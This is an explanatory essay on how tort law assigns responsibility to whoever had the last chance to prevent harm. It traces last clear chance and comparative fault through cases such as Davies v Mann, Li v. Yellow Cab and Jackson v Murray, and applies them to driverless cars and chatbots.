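# Responsibility of AI Systems and Their Developers for Harm They Had the Last Chance to Prevent

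## What it means to have the last chance to prevent harm

In law and moral philosophy, a party has the last chance to prevent a harm when it can still do so after everyone else no longer can. For example, a pedestrian walks into the road without looking, and a driver has a second or two to brake. Or a patient confides a plan to hurt somebody, and the therapist is the only other person who knows. AI systems are now in the driver's position when they steer cars through city traffic, and in something like the therapist's when people tell chatbots about their troubles and sometimes their plans. Lawyers, philosophers and economists disagree about whether having the last chance matters and, if it does, whether it brings a heavier duty, more of the blame or more of the cost.

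Every such case has a first actor, the person or organisation whose conduct creates the danger, and a last actor, the person, company or AI system with the last chance to prevent the harm. The first actor may be the victim, like the pedestrian, or may threaten somebody else, like the patient. Real accidents usually involve other parties too, such as the firm that made the brakes or the council that laid out the crossing. The labels describe only the order in which the two actors come, and either, both or neither may have been careless.

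### A pedestrian 24 metres ahead

A small piece of arithmetic makes the idea more exact. The figures are illustrative and come from no real crash.

A pedestrian looking at her phone steps out 24 m ahead of a car travelling at 12 m/s, which is about 43 km/h or 27 mph. The car can brake at 7 m/s², so each second of hard braking takes 7 m/s off its speed. Until the driver reacts, the car carries on at 12 m/s. Then the brakes bite and it slows to a halt. The two stages add up to the stopping distance:

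stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

The second term is 144 ÷ 14, or about 10.3 m, for any driver of this car at this speed, but the first depends on the driver's reaction time. A driver who reacts in 0.5 s covers 6 m before braking, needs 16.3 m to stop, and has nearly 8 m to spare. A driver who reacts in 1.5 s covers 18 m before braking and needs 28.3 m to stop. Only 6 m of road remains when that driver brakes, so the car strikes her at about 7.7 m/s, or 28 km/h.

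If she had stepped out more than 28.3 m ahead, either driver could have stopped in time, and at less than 16.3 m neither could. Between those distances, only the quicker driver would have had a last chance. At 24 m, for example, a driver would have had to react within about 1.14 s. Having a last chance therefore depends on ability as well as timing.

The calculation leaves out factors such as swerving, the horn, and a pedestrian who looks up and jumps back, but it shows two complications that matter in real cases. First, a party too late to prevent a harm may still be able to reduce it. Had she stepped out 12 m ahead, the quicker driver would have hit her at 7.7 m/s and the slower one at the full 12 m/s. Second, an earlier decision can create or destroy a last chance. At 10 m/s instead of 12, the slower driver needs only about 22 m and stops in time, so a driver who could do nothing once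 she stepped out may have lost the chance earlier by choosing a higher speed.

### Cause, duty, blame and payment

"Who is responsible for her injuries?" can mean who caused them, who had a duty to prevent them, who deserves blame, or who should pay. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) makes much the same division, which it takes from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. People often confuse these four questions, and their arguments about the last actor go wrong when they treat an answer to one as an answer to another.

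Whether someone caused a harm is the easiest question to answer and the least informative. Courts generally start with the "but-for" test, under which conduct is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The collision would not have happened if the pedestrian had not stepped into the road, or if the driver had not reacted slowly, so both caused it. Porter and colleagues require only that an actor be *a* cause of the outcome, whether or not it was the most important one.

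Because so many people meet the but-for test, lawyers add a second requirement, proximate or legal cause. The link between conduct and injury must be close enough, which usually means that the injury was of a foreseeable kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* finds no crisp definition of this requirement, only "bromides" that turn out not to mean the same thing. Proximate cause includes the idea of an intervening cause, a later act that contributes to a harm and may relieve earlier parties of responsibility for it. Anglo-American law mostly does not shift responsibility to the last actor just because that person failed to prevent the harm. On the encyclopedia's account, a later human act breaks the chain of causation only if the person acts voluntarily and with great culpability, usually intentionally and sometimes recklessly. Mere negligence is not enough,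 so the pedestrian's part in an accident still counts when the driver brakes late through inattention.

Duty needs more of the law's vocabulary. Most accident claims are claims in negligence, which is a tort, meaning a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists what the claimant must ordinarily prove:

- **Duty.** The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure others. Motorists owe one to pedestrians and to other drivers.
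- **Breach.** The defendant fell short of that duty, for instance by looking at a phone instead of the road.
- **Injury.** The claimant suffered a harm that the law recognises. Courts accept bodily injury and property damage more readily than purely financial loss.
- **Causation.** The breach caused the injury, in both the but-for and the proximate sense.

A claim fails if any one of these is missing. The driver in the example owes the pedestrian a duty and has injured her, so the dispute would be about breach, specifically why the driver took 1.5 s to react.

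The driver owes care because driving endangers people, not because the driver acts last. Suppose a stranger on the pavement sees both the pedestrian and the car and could shout a warning. The stranger may have the last chance to prevent the collision, and the pedestrian's injuries may depend as much on the stranger's silence as on the driver's slowness. Yet the common law, the judge-made law of England, the United States and countries that share their tradition, usually imposes no liability for failing to prevent harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causation gives three exceptions: the person's status (a parent's, for example), an undertaking to help, and having caused the danger. Existing law therefore does not generally accept that having the last chance to prevent harm creates a duty by itself.

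A defendant breaches a duty of care by taking less care than a reasonable person would have taken in the circumstances, and courts give little weight to what that particular defendant could manage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* illustrates this with a farmer who had been warned that his hayrick might catch fire by itself. He tried to reduce the risk but made it worse, and the fire spread and burned down his neighbour's cottages. The court accepted that he had done his best but still held him liable. The American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1881 that a clumsy man's defects would no doubt be "allowed for in the courts of heaven", but that his slips trouble his neighbours as much as guilty neglect would.

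In negligence, a person is at fault if they fail to meet this external standard. The driver is at fault if they took 1.5 s because of a text message. If a reasonable driver would have taken just as long, the driver is not at fault and the claim fails, even though a quicker driver would have stopped. The case is harder if the driver was paying full attention but is slower than most people. The law may well find fault there, as it did with the farmer.

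Moral blame has stricter conditions than legal fault. Porter and colleagues count an outcome as someone's doing only if the person caused it, could in practice have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. To deserve resentment or punishment for it, the person must also have fallen short of a moral duty or of the care that people owe one another. The attentive but slow driver could not have chosen to react faster, so is not to blame for reacting slowly, but might be to blame for driving at 12 m/s while knowing how slow those reactions were. A person can therefore be legally at fault without being morally to blame, even in a traffic accident that involves no AI system.

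The law can require people to pay for harm even when they were not at fault. Under products liability, a commercial seller pays for injuries that a defective product causes, however careful the seller was. Employers pay for torts that their employees commit on the job. The Congressional Research Service notes that one reason courts give for the products rule is that a business is often better placed than an injured consumer to bear the loss or insure against it. New Zealand has gone further and replaced negligence suits for personal injury with a public insurance scheme. Courts have sometimes made payment depend on who had the last chance to prevent the harm. The clearest example is the last clear chance rule, under which a careless victim still recovers in full if the defendant had the final opportunity to avoid the harm and carelessly missed it.

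With one change to the example, the four questions have different answers. The driver is alert and presses the pedal at 0.5 s, but a defective part delays the brakes by a second, so the car still hits the pedestrian at 7.7 m/s. The pedestrian's step into the road and the defect are both causes. The driver had a duty of care and met it. The pedestrian was careless and may deserve some blame. The manufacturer may have to pay at least part of her loss, even if nobody at the company did anything a reasonable engineer would have avoided.

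### Machines as last actors

AI systems enter this structure in three ways, which differ enough that an argument that works for one may fail for another.

In the first kind of case, the machine has physical control. The software in a driverless car controls the brakes, and the stopping-distance formula applies to it directly, with human reaction time replaced by the time the system takes to detect the pedestrian and respond. Waymo already sells rides in cars with no human driver. A household robot that cleans around a small child is another example.

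A chatbot cannot physically stop someone who may harm themselves or another person. It can refuse, warn, urge the person to get help or, if its developer has set this up, alert somebody. Any harm that follows depends on a human decision, and nobody can calculate when it becomes too late to prevent it. Legislators and state governments have begun to act anyway. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that New York's law of October 2026 prohibits a dozen features of companion chatbots when the user is under 18 and lets the state attorney general sue developers over violations. In the same month, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults in breach of consumer protection law. Both measures direct legal action at the company, but neither amounts to a general duty to rescue.

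In the remaining kind of case, a machine and a human back each other up, as when a clinician checks an AI system's treatment recommendation or a safety driver sits behind the wheel of a test vehicle. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge the Uber unit that ran the car. Porter and colleagues accept that the safety driver had been negligent, but object that she alone carried criminal liability despite well-documented engineering failures.

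In these arrangements it can be hard to say who the last actor was. Suppose the car in the example hands control to its human occupant at the moment the pedestrian steps out, and the occupant needs 1.5 s to look up and brake. The human is nominally the last actor but, given these timings, had no chance to stop. The machine did have a chance if it could have braked within half a second. Porter and colleagues point out that it is unrealistic to expect a person to take over an autonomous vehicle instantly.

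### Why the law looks past the machine

The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, explains in its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) that AI systems have no separate legal personality and cannot be sued or prosecuted. Even when an AI system could have acted to prevent harm, someone with a claim has to find a person or company to answer for it. Porter and colleagues believe the same holds in every legal system. They also deny that AI systems are moral agents, which is more contested.

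For now, legal responsibility for what an AI system does or fails to do falls on people and companies, and some American states have written this rule into statute. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts twelve states with bills since 2022 that would declare AI systems non-conscious, bar them from legal personhood or make related provisions, and four where such bills have passed: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. One of the main motives is to keep humans accountable for harms. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) calls the laws premature and too categorical, but even the critics are arguing about what the law should leave open for later.

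The usual candidates for having had the last chance to prevent harm are the developer, which builds the system, and the deployer, which puts it into use. An article in Lawfare points out that under American law a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, so developers of advanced AI already face liability if they are negligent. Liability is less clear further along the supply chain. The Law Commission gives the example of a hospital using an AI diagnostic tool. The hospital could prevent harm by switching the tool off, but may have had little say in its design. The firm that prepared the training data may have shaped the tool's behaviour a great deal, but is far from the patient. Courts consider the ability to prevent harm, among other factors, when deciding who owes a duty, and here the hospital and the data firm each have that ability in different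 forms and at different times.

An employer is liable for an employee's torts, but this rule does not help a claimant much when a machine does the work, because a machine that owes no legal duties commits no torts. The claimant has to look instead for carelessness by a person or company, or for a defect in a product.

The Law Commission imagines a household robot that its makers tested rigorously and trained to avoid people. While cleaning, it injures an infant for reasons nobody can establish. The makers might argue that the injury was unforeseeable, or that the robot's unpredicted behaviour was an intervening cause. The first argument is weak, because even a very unlikely harm can count as foreseeable, and a robot that shares a floor with an infant might obviously hurt the child. The second fits poorly with the doctrine of intervening causes, which concerns responsible people who act on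 purpose. The makers' better defence is that they took every reasonable precaution and so breached no duty. If they did, a negligence claim against them fails, and the robot, which was the last actor, cannot be a defendant.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which issues non-binding statements on how existing law applies to new technology, concluded in July 2026 that English law can largely deal with AI harms without a special regime, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). The Law Commission is more cautious about possible gaps in liability, though it notes that many harms people do to one another also leave nobody liable.

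## The case for holding the last actor fully responsible

In the early nineteenth century, English judges adopted contributory negligence, the rule that a victim who was at all at fault recovers no damages. In *Butterfield v. Forrester* (1809), a man rode fast from a public house one evening and hit an obstruction in the road. He had no claim because there was still enough light to see the obstruction from a hundred yards away, and he could have avoided it with ordinary care.

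Contributory negligence has the awkward consequence that a driver who comes across a careless person in the road can run that person over and owe nothing, because the victim's own fault defeats the claim. Under the last clear chance rule, the driver pays for the whole loss instead.

### A donkey in the road

The rule goes back to *Davies v Mann*, an 1842 decision of the Court of Exchequer. Davies had fettered his donkey's forefeet and turned it out on a public highway about eight yards wide, where it grazed at one side. Mann's wagon, drawn by three horses, came down a slight slope at what a witness called "a smartish pace", with the driver some distance behind the horses. The wagon knocked the donkey down and ran over it, and the donkey died soon afterwards.

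According to the law report of *Davies v. Mann*, which Jim Whitney reprints for an economics course, the trial judge told the jury that even if leaving a fettered donkey on the highway was illegal, they should find for Davies if the driver could have avoided the accident with ordinary care. They did, and awarded him 40 shillings. Mann's lawyer asked for a new trial, arguing from *Butterfield* that neither side can sue when both are at fault.

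The judges disagreed. Casebriefs, a website for law students, attributes the opinions to Lord Abinger and Baron Parke. Abinger thought it made no difference whether the donkey should have been there, since the driver could have avoided it with proper care and did not. Parke said the driver had to go at a pace likely to prevent harm. Otherwise, he said, a man could justify driving over goods left on the highway or a person asleep there, or deliberately driving into a carriage on the wrong side of the road.

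Parke's example of the sleeping man is still the best argument for the rule. Only the driver can still prevent the harm, and if the sleeper's carelessness cancels the driver's liability, the law gives the driver no reason to take care. This shows that the driver should bear some liability, but not that he should bear all of it, as the rule requires.

### What the last actor must have known

American courts turned the decision into a set of conditions, most of them about knowledge. The best-known version is in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's influential summary of American common law. It distinguishes two kinds of careless victim.

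Section 479 covers the helpless victim, who immediately before the harm can no longer avoid it by reasonable vigilance and care. This victim recovers damages if the defendant knew of the situation and had reason to realise the danger, or would have discovered the situation by keeping the lookout that the law required. The Court of Appeals of Tennessee (1981) said that the defendant does not need actual knowledge.

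Section 480 covers the inattentive victim, who could still avoid the harm by looking up. Here the defendant must actually have known of the victim's situation and had reason to realise that the victim was not paying attention. Both sections also require that the defendant then carelessly failed to use a remaining chance to prevent the harm.

Treating the two victims differently makes some sense. An inattentive victim can escape until the last moment, so if neither party is looking, neither has an advantage, but a driver who has seen the danger does.

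California used a single formula for both. The Supreme Court of California's *Brandelius v. City & County of San Francisco* (1957) concerned a man who got off a cable car on his way to work in 1952 and found himself between two tracks, where passing cars leave 1 foot 10 inches of free space. A car going the other way killed him. The court restated the rule in three parts:

1. The victim was in a position of danger and, through his own negligence, could no longer escape by ordinary care, either because escape was physically impossible or because he was totally unaware of the danger.
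2. The defendant knew that the victim was in a position of danger, and knew or should have known that he could not escape.
3. The defendant then had the last clear chance to avoid the accident by ordinary care and failed to take it, and the accident resulted.

Under the second part, the defendant must actually have known about the danger, but it is enough that a careful person would have known that the victim could not escape. California was therefore harder than the Restatement on a helpless victim whom the defendant never saw. *Humanitarian Doctrine in Missouri* explains that Missouri's "humanitarian doctrine", by contrast, gave the defendant a duty to see the victim, so failing to see was no excuse.

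| What a careless victim recovers | Defendant saw a helpless victim | Defendant should have seen a helpless victim | Defendant saw an inattentive victim | Defendant should have seen an inattentive victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement (Second) | Everything | Everything | Everything | Nothing |
| California | Everything | Nothing | Everything | Nothing |
| Missouri | Everything | Everything | Everything | Everything |

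*Brandelius* also settled when the defendant's chance begins. A streetcar driver who sees a pedestrian on the track a long way ahead can reasonably assume that the pedestrian will move. The chance begins only when the driver should realise that the pedestrian will not. The trial judge had given the jury a standard instruction that lawyers and judges had used for more than 13 years. It could be read to mean that the chance began earlier, at the first sight of danger, and the court upheld an order for a new trial. Justice Carter dissented, saying he was "more confused, after reading the majority opinion, than ever before" about when the rule applied.

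### The later fault as the real cause

Courts usually justified the rule as a matter of causation. The California judges said that when the rule applies, the victim's negligence becomes "remote rather than proximate", meaning that it was only a background condition and the defendant caused the accident.

The Yale law professor Fleming James argued against this explanation in *Last Clear Chance* (1938). Suppose a careless pedestrian and a careless streetcar driver collide, and the jolt injures a passenger. The passenger can sue both, because the pedestrian's carelessness is a proximate cause of the passenger's injury. That carelessness can hardly stop being a cause of the same collision when the pedestrian sues. James thought the courts had kept applying an older principle, under which only the last wrongdoer was held responsible, long after they had abandoned it for defendants in general.

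The courts also did not follow the order of events consistently. James describes a deaf man who walks towards a streetcar track without looking. The driver sees him for a long time and sounds the gong, but fails to realise that the man has not heard it. The car needs 40 feet to stop, while the man can stop immediately, so the man has the later chance to prevent the accident. Most courts nevertheless let him recover damages, because the driver knew he was there. If the driver had carelessly failed to see him, nearly every court would have denied him damages, even though the order of events would have been the same.

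Some judges admitted that the rule holding the last actor responsible did not rest on causation alone. In *M'Lean v Bell* (1932), Lord Wright accepted that a pedestrian's attempt to cross the road was a necessary part of the accident, but said that the decision must turn "not simply on causation, but on responsibility". Responsibility is a more honest basis for the rule, but anyone defending it on that basis has to explain why the last actor is more responsible.

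### Disregarding a danger in plain sight

The natural explanation is that the last actor is more to blame. Davies took a risk that something might come along the road, whereas Mann's driver had a donkey in front of him. James quotes a 1927 United States Supreme Court decision, which said that the rule assumes "he is the more culpable whose opportunity to avoid the injury was later". He also points out that a careless pedestrian mostly endangers himself while a careless driver endangers other people, a difference that has nothing to do with timing.

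This account fits the decisions much better. It explains why so many courts cared whether the defendant had actually seen the victim, and why the deaf man could win despite having the later chance. In *Alford v. Magee* (1952), the High Court of Australia developed the idea further, reasoning that a careless victim should sometimes recover because the two parties' positions were so different that it would be unfair to call the victim the author of his own harm. One such case is a defendant who was "master of the situation" and chose to run a risk. A steamship meeting a sailing barge might be in that position, and a motorist meeting a pedestrian is often in a similar one. On this view, control matters more than who had the last chance, and I suspect most people who like the rule are drawn to this version of it.

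Who acted last is a poor guide to who was more at fault. James noticed that under the rule a company could improve its legal position by being more careless. If a streetcar has good brakes and its driver fails to look, the company is liable because looking would have prevented the accident. If the streetcar has no working brakes, looking would not have prevented the accident, so there was no last chance and the company is not liable. Most American courts accepted this result, but the Privy Council refused to in *British Columbia Electric Railway v Loach* (1916).

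The rule also makes no allowance for degrees of blame. Suppose a pedestrian loses $10,000 in an accident for which a jury would put 60 per cent of the fault on the driver and the rest on her. She gets nothing under contributory negligence and $10,000 under last clear chance, though dividing the loss by fault would give her $6,000.

### An escape from contributory negligence

James hypothesized that courts used last clear chance to keep careless victims from recovering nothing, not because they believed the last actor deserved to bear the whole loss. He thought most people want a careless victim to recover something, but less than a blameless one would, and that judges used the doctrine because they could not openly divide the loss. He conceded that this was hard to prove. His evidence was the pattern of decisions, the spread of statutes that divided losses, and the opinion of many jurors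 and trial lawyers that juries quietly reduced damages in proportion to fault.

If juries did that anyway, the rule mattered mainly because it decided which cases reached them. A judge who found the victim clearly careless would dismiss the claim unless there was evidence of a last clear chance. Reaching a jury helped plaintiffs greatly, since court statistics suggested that they won about three in four jury verdicts. Many of the technicalities about who saw what, and when, therefore helped decide whether a case went to a jury, which might then ignore them.

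The Canadian law professor Malcolm MacIntyre reached a similar view in *The Rationale of Last Clear Chance* (1940). He expected the rule to disappear because statutes that divided the loss served its purpose more completely. But in *Last Clear Chance After Thirty Years Under the Apportionment Statutes* (1955), he complained that the Supreme Court of Canada was still reluctant to abandon it. He argued that the search for whoever "caused" the harm had only ever been a crude search for the more negligent party, and that continuing it was absurd once courts could compare the parties' negligence directly.

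This is convincing as history but weak as a defence of the rule, because it depends on another rule being bad. The rule does not even reliably help victims. The Alberta Law Reform Institute, which recommended abolishing it, pointed out that a victim who had the last clear chance recovered nothing, however careless the defendant had been. Quebec accepted shared fault in 1899 and, according to *Avoiding Last Clear Chance*, had no trouble afterwards with either contributory negligence or the last clear chance rule used to escape it.

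Most common law jurisdictions have since replaced both with some form of shared fault, but the rule survives in places. The law firm Patterson Harkavy describes *Hill v. Thompson*, in which a car hit a 15-year-old who was crossing a highway without paying attention. The court held that she was negligent. But the driver had seen her near the road as he started down a hill and did not brake until she was in the road, so a jury had to decide whether he had missed a last clear chance to avoid her.

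### When both faults last until the impact

The rule works best when one party's mistake is over before the other's begins, as with the donkey. In many accidents, the mistakes overlap. James imagines a pedestrian, lost in thought, whose path slowly converges with a streetcar's while the driver counts fares. Neither notices the danger until the collision. In Connecticut, the pedestrian's claim depended on whether the driver could still have prevented the accident after the pedestrian crossed the line of the streetcar's overhang. An instant's difference in when the driver's last chance ended could therefore decide whether the pedestrian recovered full damages or nothing. James thought this was an absurd way to measure fault, and he seems right.

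The House of Lords considered the problem in *The Volute* (1921), a case about a collision between the steamship *Volute* and the destroyer HMS *Radstock*. Lord Birkenhead said that two negligent acts can come so close together, with the second so "mixed up" with the situation created by the first, that the party who was negligent second can still point to the first act as part of the cause. He wanted courts to treat the question broadly and with common sense. *Swadling v Cooper* (1931) raised the same difficulty in a case about a car and a motorcycle that collided at a crossroads.

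Faster traffic made such cases common. *Alford v. Magee* arose from another collision between a car and a motorcycle, this time in Melbourne. The motorcyclist died. The judge told the jury about the last opportunity rule, and the jury awarded the motorcyclist's widow and children £3,450. The High Court held that the rule did not apply, and the widow faced a new trial. Everything that mattered had happened within two or three seconds, and the driver had no opportunity or advantage that the motorcyclist lacked.

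The High Court traced the phrase "last opportunity" to John Salmond's 1907 textbook on torts, which had tried to reduce a confusing body of cases to one usable test. The judges wrote, "The intended panacea has been almost a poison." By 1919, Salmond himself thought it impracticable to find a satisfactory rule that put the whole liability on one of two negligent people.

### Software in the driver's place

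Judges made these rules for people who drove wagons and streetcars. In *Brandelius*, the city was the defendant because it ran the cable cars, but its liability depended on what the car's operator knew. A driverless car has no human operator, and its software cannot be a defendant, so a court would first have to decide whether what the software registered counts as something its developer or deployer knew.

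If a court required a human to have known of the danger, a careless victim could never win under California's rule, because no human would have known. A company could then avoid the rule by removing the driver, which seems a good reason to treat the system's information as the company's knowledge. The rest of the analysis assumes a court would do so.

A car's software typically detects an object, classifies it as a pedestrian or a plastic bag, and predicts where it will go. These steps correspond roughly to the two pieces of knowledge in *Brandelius*. Detecting and classifying a person in the car's path looks like knowledge that she is in a position of danger. Predicting that she will not move out of the way looks like knowledge that she cannot escape. For this second piece, it would be enough that a careful system would have made the prediction, even if the car's software did not.

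The case is harder when the software detects an object in the road but misclassifies it, for example by taking a pedestrian for a bag. Strictly, it has not discovered a person in danger. However, the High Court of Australia discusses an old railway case in which an engine driver did not know what was obstructing his train but unreasonably ignored a warning. The company could not use his ignorance as a defense. By the same reasoning, an unexplained object straight ahead should be enough to require caution, whatever label the software gives it. California requires actual knowledge, so the result there might still be the opposite.

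A logged risk score is further from knowledge. Suppose a chatbot's safety system gives each of 1,000 conversations a 2 per cent chance of involving a user in serious danger. If the scores are accurate, the company can expect about 20 such users, but it does not know who they are, and the rule concerns a defendant who knows of a particular victim's situation. A 90 per cent score for one user comes much closer to such knowledge, but nothing in the cases indicates where between 2 and 90 per cent knowledge begins.

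A system that senses its surroundings constantly can still fail to discover something it should have discovered. Its camera can record a pedestrian whom the software then fails to detect, much as a driver can look at someone without noticing them. Constant sensing removes the excuse of not having looked, but people can still dispute whether the system should have understood what it recorded.

Even so, better sensing would move many cases to a different part of the table above. Under section 480, a pedestrian who steps out while looking at her phone, and could still step back, recovers nothing if a human driver is also on the phone and never sees her. If a driverless car detects her at once but brakes late because of careless design, she recovers full damages, even though she was equally careless and the car did better than the driver at detecting her. A developer with only this rule in mind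 would have a reason to build a car that detects less, which is a version of James's point about the brakes. Missouri's approach avoids this problem by treating a failure to see the victim the same as seeing her, but it also awards full damages to every careless victim whom a careful driver could have saved.

It should at least become easier to prove that the last actor knew of the danger. *The Last Hurrah for Last Clear Chance* (2018) describes a Georgia case in which a car hit a man leaving a liquor store in the dark. The appeal court ordered a new trial because there was no evidence that the driver "saw and knew" of the man's danger. In a 1969 California case excerpted by Alexi, the court held that a jury could find that a driver had known of the danger despite his denial. A time-stamped record of what a car detected could settle either dispute, if the company keeps it.

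The last chance also had to be "clear". James notes that courts generally allowed a defendant the time a normal person needs to react to something unexpected, perhaps a second. The Arizona Court of Appeals (1980) cites an Idaho decision that there was no last clear chance when the danger became apparent only 0.6 to 0.7 seconds before the accident, which is barely enough time for a human driver to reach the brake.

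Software might react in 0.2 s, to take an illustrative figure. With the same braking rate as before, 7 m/s², and 0.7 s of road ahead at the car's current speed v, the car can stop if:

0.2v + v² ÷ 14 ≤ 0.7v

This holds for speeds up to 7 m/s, or about 25 km/h. At that speed the software has a chance that no ordinary driver would have had. At 12 m/s it cannot stop in time, but it can reduce the impact speed from 43 km/h to about 28 km/h. Under the California formula, the victim would get no credit for a missed chance to slow the impact, because the formula concerns chances to avoid the accident altogether.

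Half a second may not be a *clear* chance. Justice Schauer, dissenting in *Daniels v. City & County of San Francisco*, complained that his colleagues had turned the last clear chance into the "last possible chance", and the same objection could be made to applying the doctrine to fast software. The High Court of Australia also insisted that a missed opportunity counts only if missing it was a failure to take reasonable care. A car that fails to stop within 0.7 seconds is not at fault if a court compares its software with a reasonable human driver, but it may be if the court compares it with other systems that would have stopped. In that case, last clear chance would make the car's maker or operator liable for all of the careless pedestrian's damages.

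## The case for dividing responsibility by comparative fault

Under comparative fault, most common-law courts now divide a loss among the parties in proportion to their fault, instead of having to give a careless victim either everything or nothing. Missing the last chance to prevent the harm can change the size of each share, but it does not determine who pays.

### Why courts gave up the all-or-nothing rules

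Courts could divide losses in shipping cases before they could on land. A 1910 convention on collisions at sea allowed them to split the loss between two ships. The British Parliament applied the same idea on land in the Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945. Under section 1(1), a victim's own fault no longer defeats the claim. Instead, the judge reduces the damages by an amount that is "just and equitable" given the victim's share in the responsibility for the damage.

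The wording refers to the damage, not the accident. In *Froom v Butcher*, the Court of Appeal reduced a motorist's damages by 20 per cent because he had not worn a seat belt, although this had not contributed to the collision.

California changed its rule 30 years after Britain, in the state Supreme Court's decision in *Li v. Yellow Cab Co* (1975). Nga Li was turning left across three lanes of oncoming traffic in Los Angeles to reach a service station when a taxi came over the crest of a hill at about 30 mph, passed a yellow light and hit her car. The trial judge found both drivers negligent, so she recovered nothing. By 1975, 25 states had passed statutes that divided losses. Florida's supreme court had made the change itself in 1973, and California's did the same.

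Supporters of comparative fault argued mainly that if people pay because they were at fault, the amount should depend on how much they were at fault. They also quoted the torts scholar William Prosser, who doubted that the old rule made anyone more careful. He wrote that speeding drivers do not think about losing a future lawsuit, and that a rule that lets careless defendants off could just as easily encourage accidents.

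The judges added that juries were already secretly reducing damages for careless victims, as Fleming James had suspected in the 1930s. Lewis Powell, later a justice of the United States Supreme Court, had seen the same habit as a reason to keep the strict rule, because he thought juries favoured plaintiffs and wanted a check on them. But a rule that juries often ignore treats victims differently depending on whether their jury follows it, which is hard to defend as fair.

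Justice Clark dissented because California's legislature had put contributory negligence into the Civil Code in 1872, and he thought only the legislature could remove it. The majority replied that the legislators had meant to soften the rule with last clear chance because judges at the time had no method for dividing a loss, and that they had not meant to stop courts from finding a better solution.

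The court abolished last clear chance in the same decision. It reasoned that once a careless victim could recover part of her loss, a rule that gave her all of it would be a "windfall". The American Law Institute took the same view in the 2000 volume of its Restatement (Third) of Torts on apportionment of liability. Jurors can still consider a missed last chance when they set each party's percentage of responsibility. They also consider what each party knew about the risk, whether anyone meant to do harm, and how strongly each party's conduct was connected to the injury.

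### What each rule pays

Suppose a driverless car hits a careless pedestrian, who loses $100,000. The car had a last clear chance to avoid her and missed it, and a court treats the company that runs the car as responsible for that. She would recover:

| Rule | Victim 40% at fault, company 60% | Victim 60% at fault, company 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence alone | $0 | $0 |
| Contributory negligence with last clear chance | $100,000 | $100,000 |
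| Pure comparative fault | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Comparative fault with a bar above half | $60,000 | $0 |

The victim recovers the same amount in both columns under the first two rules because neither depends on the percentages. The last two rules give different results only when the victim is more to blame than the company. According to Justia's *Comparative & Contributory Negligence Laws*, more than 30 American states have some version of the bar and about a dozen use the pure rule.

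People who favour the bar think it is wrong for the party more at fault to collect from the party less at fault. The California court chose the pure rule anyway, saying that the bar only moves the "lottery" of contributory negligence to a different place. In the example, a pedestrian with 50 per cent of the fault receives $50,000 under the bar, and one with 51 per cent receives nothing. Under the pure rule, each percentage point of fault reduces the award by $1,000. Some states set the bar at exactly half, and Wisconsin's version led to many appeals about whether the victim's fault had equalled the defendant's. The sharp cutoff is a strong argument for the pure rule, because courts cannot measure fault to within one percentage point, or even ten.

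### A girl behind a school bus

The UK Supreme Court's *Jackson v Murray and another* (2015) shows how far judges can differ. On a January evening in 2004, a 13-year-old girl got off a school minibus on an unlit country road in Scotland. She stepped out from behind it and ran into the path of a car travelling at about 50 mph. The driver could see the bus from at least 200 m away but did not slow down. He said the risk of children running out was "not his fault". She was in his line of vision for about 1.5 seconds, but he did not notice her until the car hit her.

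Looking would not have been enough, because she had stepped out only 30 to 40 m ahead and he could not have stopped. His important mistake was not slowing down earlier. The trial judge found that he should have driven the last 100 m before the bus at no more than 40 mph. That distance takes 4.47 seconds at 50 mph and 5.59 seconds at 40 mph, and the extra 1.12 seconds would have been enough for her to get across.

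The driver therefore had no last clear chance once she appeared. She would have recovered nothing under contributory negligence, and she could not have relied on the last clear chance rule.

Under the 1945 Act, all three courts allowed her some damages, but they divided responsibility differently on the same facts. The trial judge held her 90 per cent responsible for "an act of reckless folly". The appeal court reduced this to 70 per cent. It thought she had been careless but not reckless, and that a 13-year-old would find it hard to judge a car's speed from its headlights at dusk. The Supreme Court reduced her share to 50 per cent, by three votes to two. On a loss of £100,000, she would have received £10,000, then £30,000, then £50,000.

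Lord Reed, who wrote for the majority, explained that judges weigh how much each party's conduct contributed to the damage (its "causative potency") and how blameworthy it was. He thought the driver's conduct had contributed at least as much as the girl's. She would have been unhurt if she had waited, or if he had slowed down and kept a lookout. Lord Reed also thought the driver was at least as much to blame, because he drove past an obvious hazard at a speed likely to kill anyone he hit.

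Causative potency is the more puzzling of these. If the accident would not have happened without either party's conduct, it is not obvious how one could be *more* of a cause. Lord Reed's answer was to compare cases. Sometimes a pedestrian steps in front of a car that is being driven sensibly and turns a safe situation into an accident. In other cases she has been visible for a long time, and the driver simply runs into her. The earlier decisions he discussed range between these:

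| Case | What happened | Pedestrian's share |
|---|---|---|
| *McCluskey v Wallace* | A 10-year-old crossed carelessly; an attentive driver could have avoided her | 20% |
| *Baker v Willoughby* | Each had a clear view of the other for 200 yards; the driver was speeding, not looking, or both | 25% |
| *Eagle v Chambers* | A distressed woman walked down the middle of a well-lit road; a driver impaired by alcohol failed to see her | 40% |
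| *Jackson v Murray* | A 13-year-old ran out from behind a bus; the driver was going too fast to stop | 50% |
| *Ehrari v Curry* | A pedestrian stepped straight in front of a car at a reasonable speed; the driver reacted too slowly | 70% |

Drivers who had plenty of time to avoid the pedestrian bear most of the loss in these cases, so the last chance still matters, but it isn't the only factor. The driver in *Eagle* had ample opportunity to avoid the pedestrian and had been drinking, yet the pedestrian's share was twice that of the child in *McCluskey*, presumably because an adult should know better than to walk down the middle of a road.

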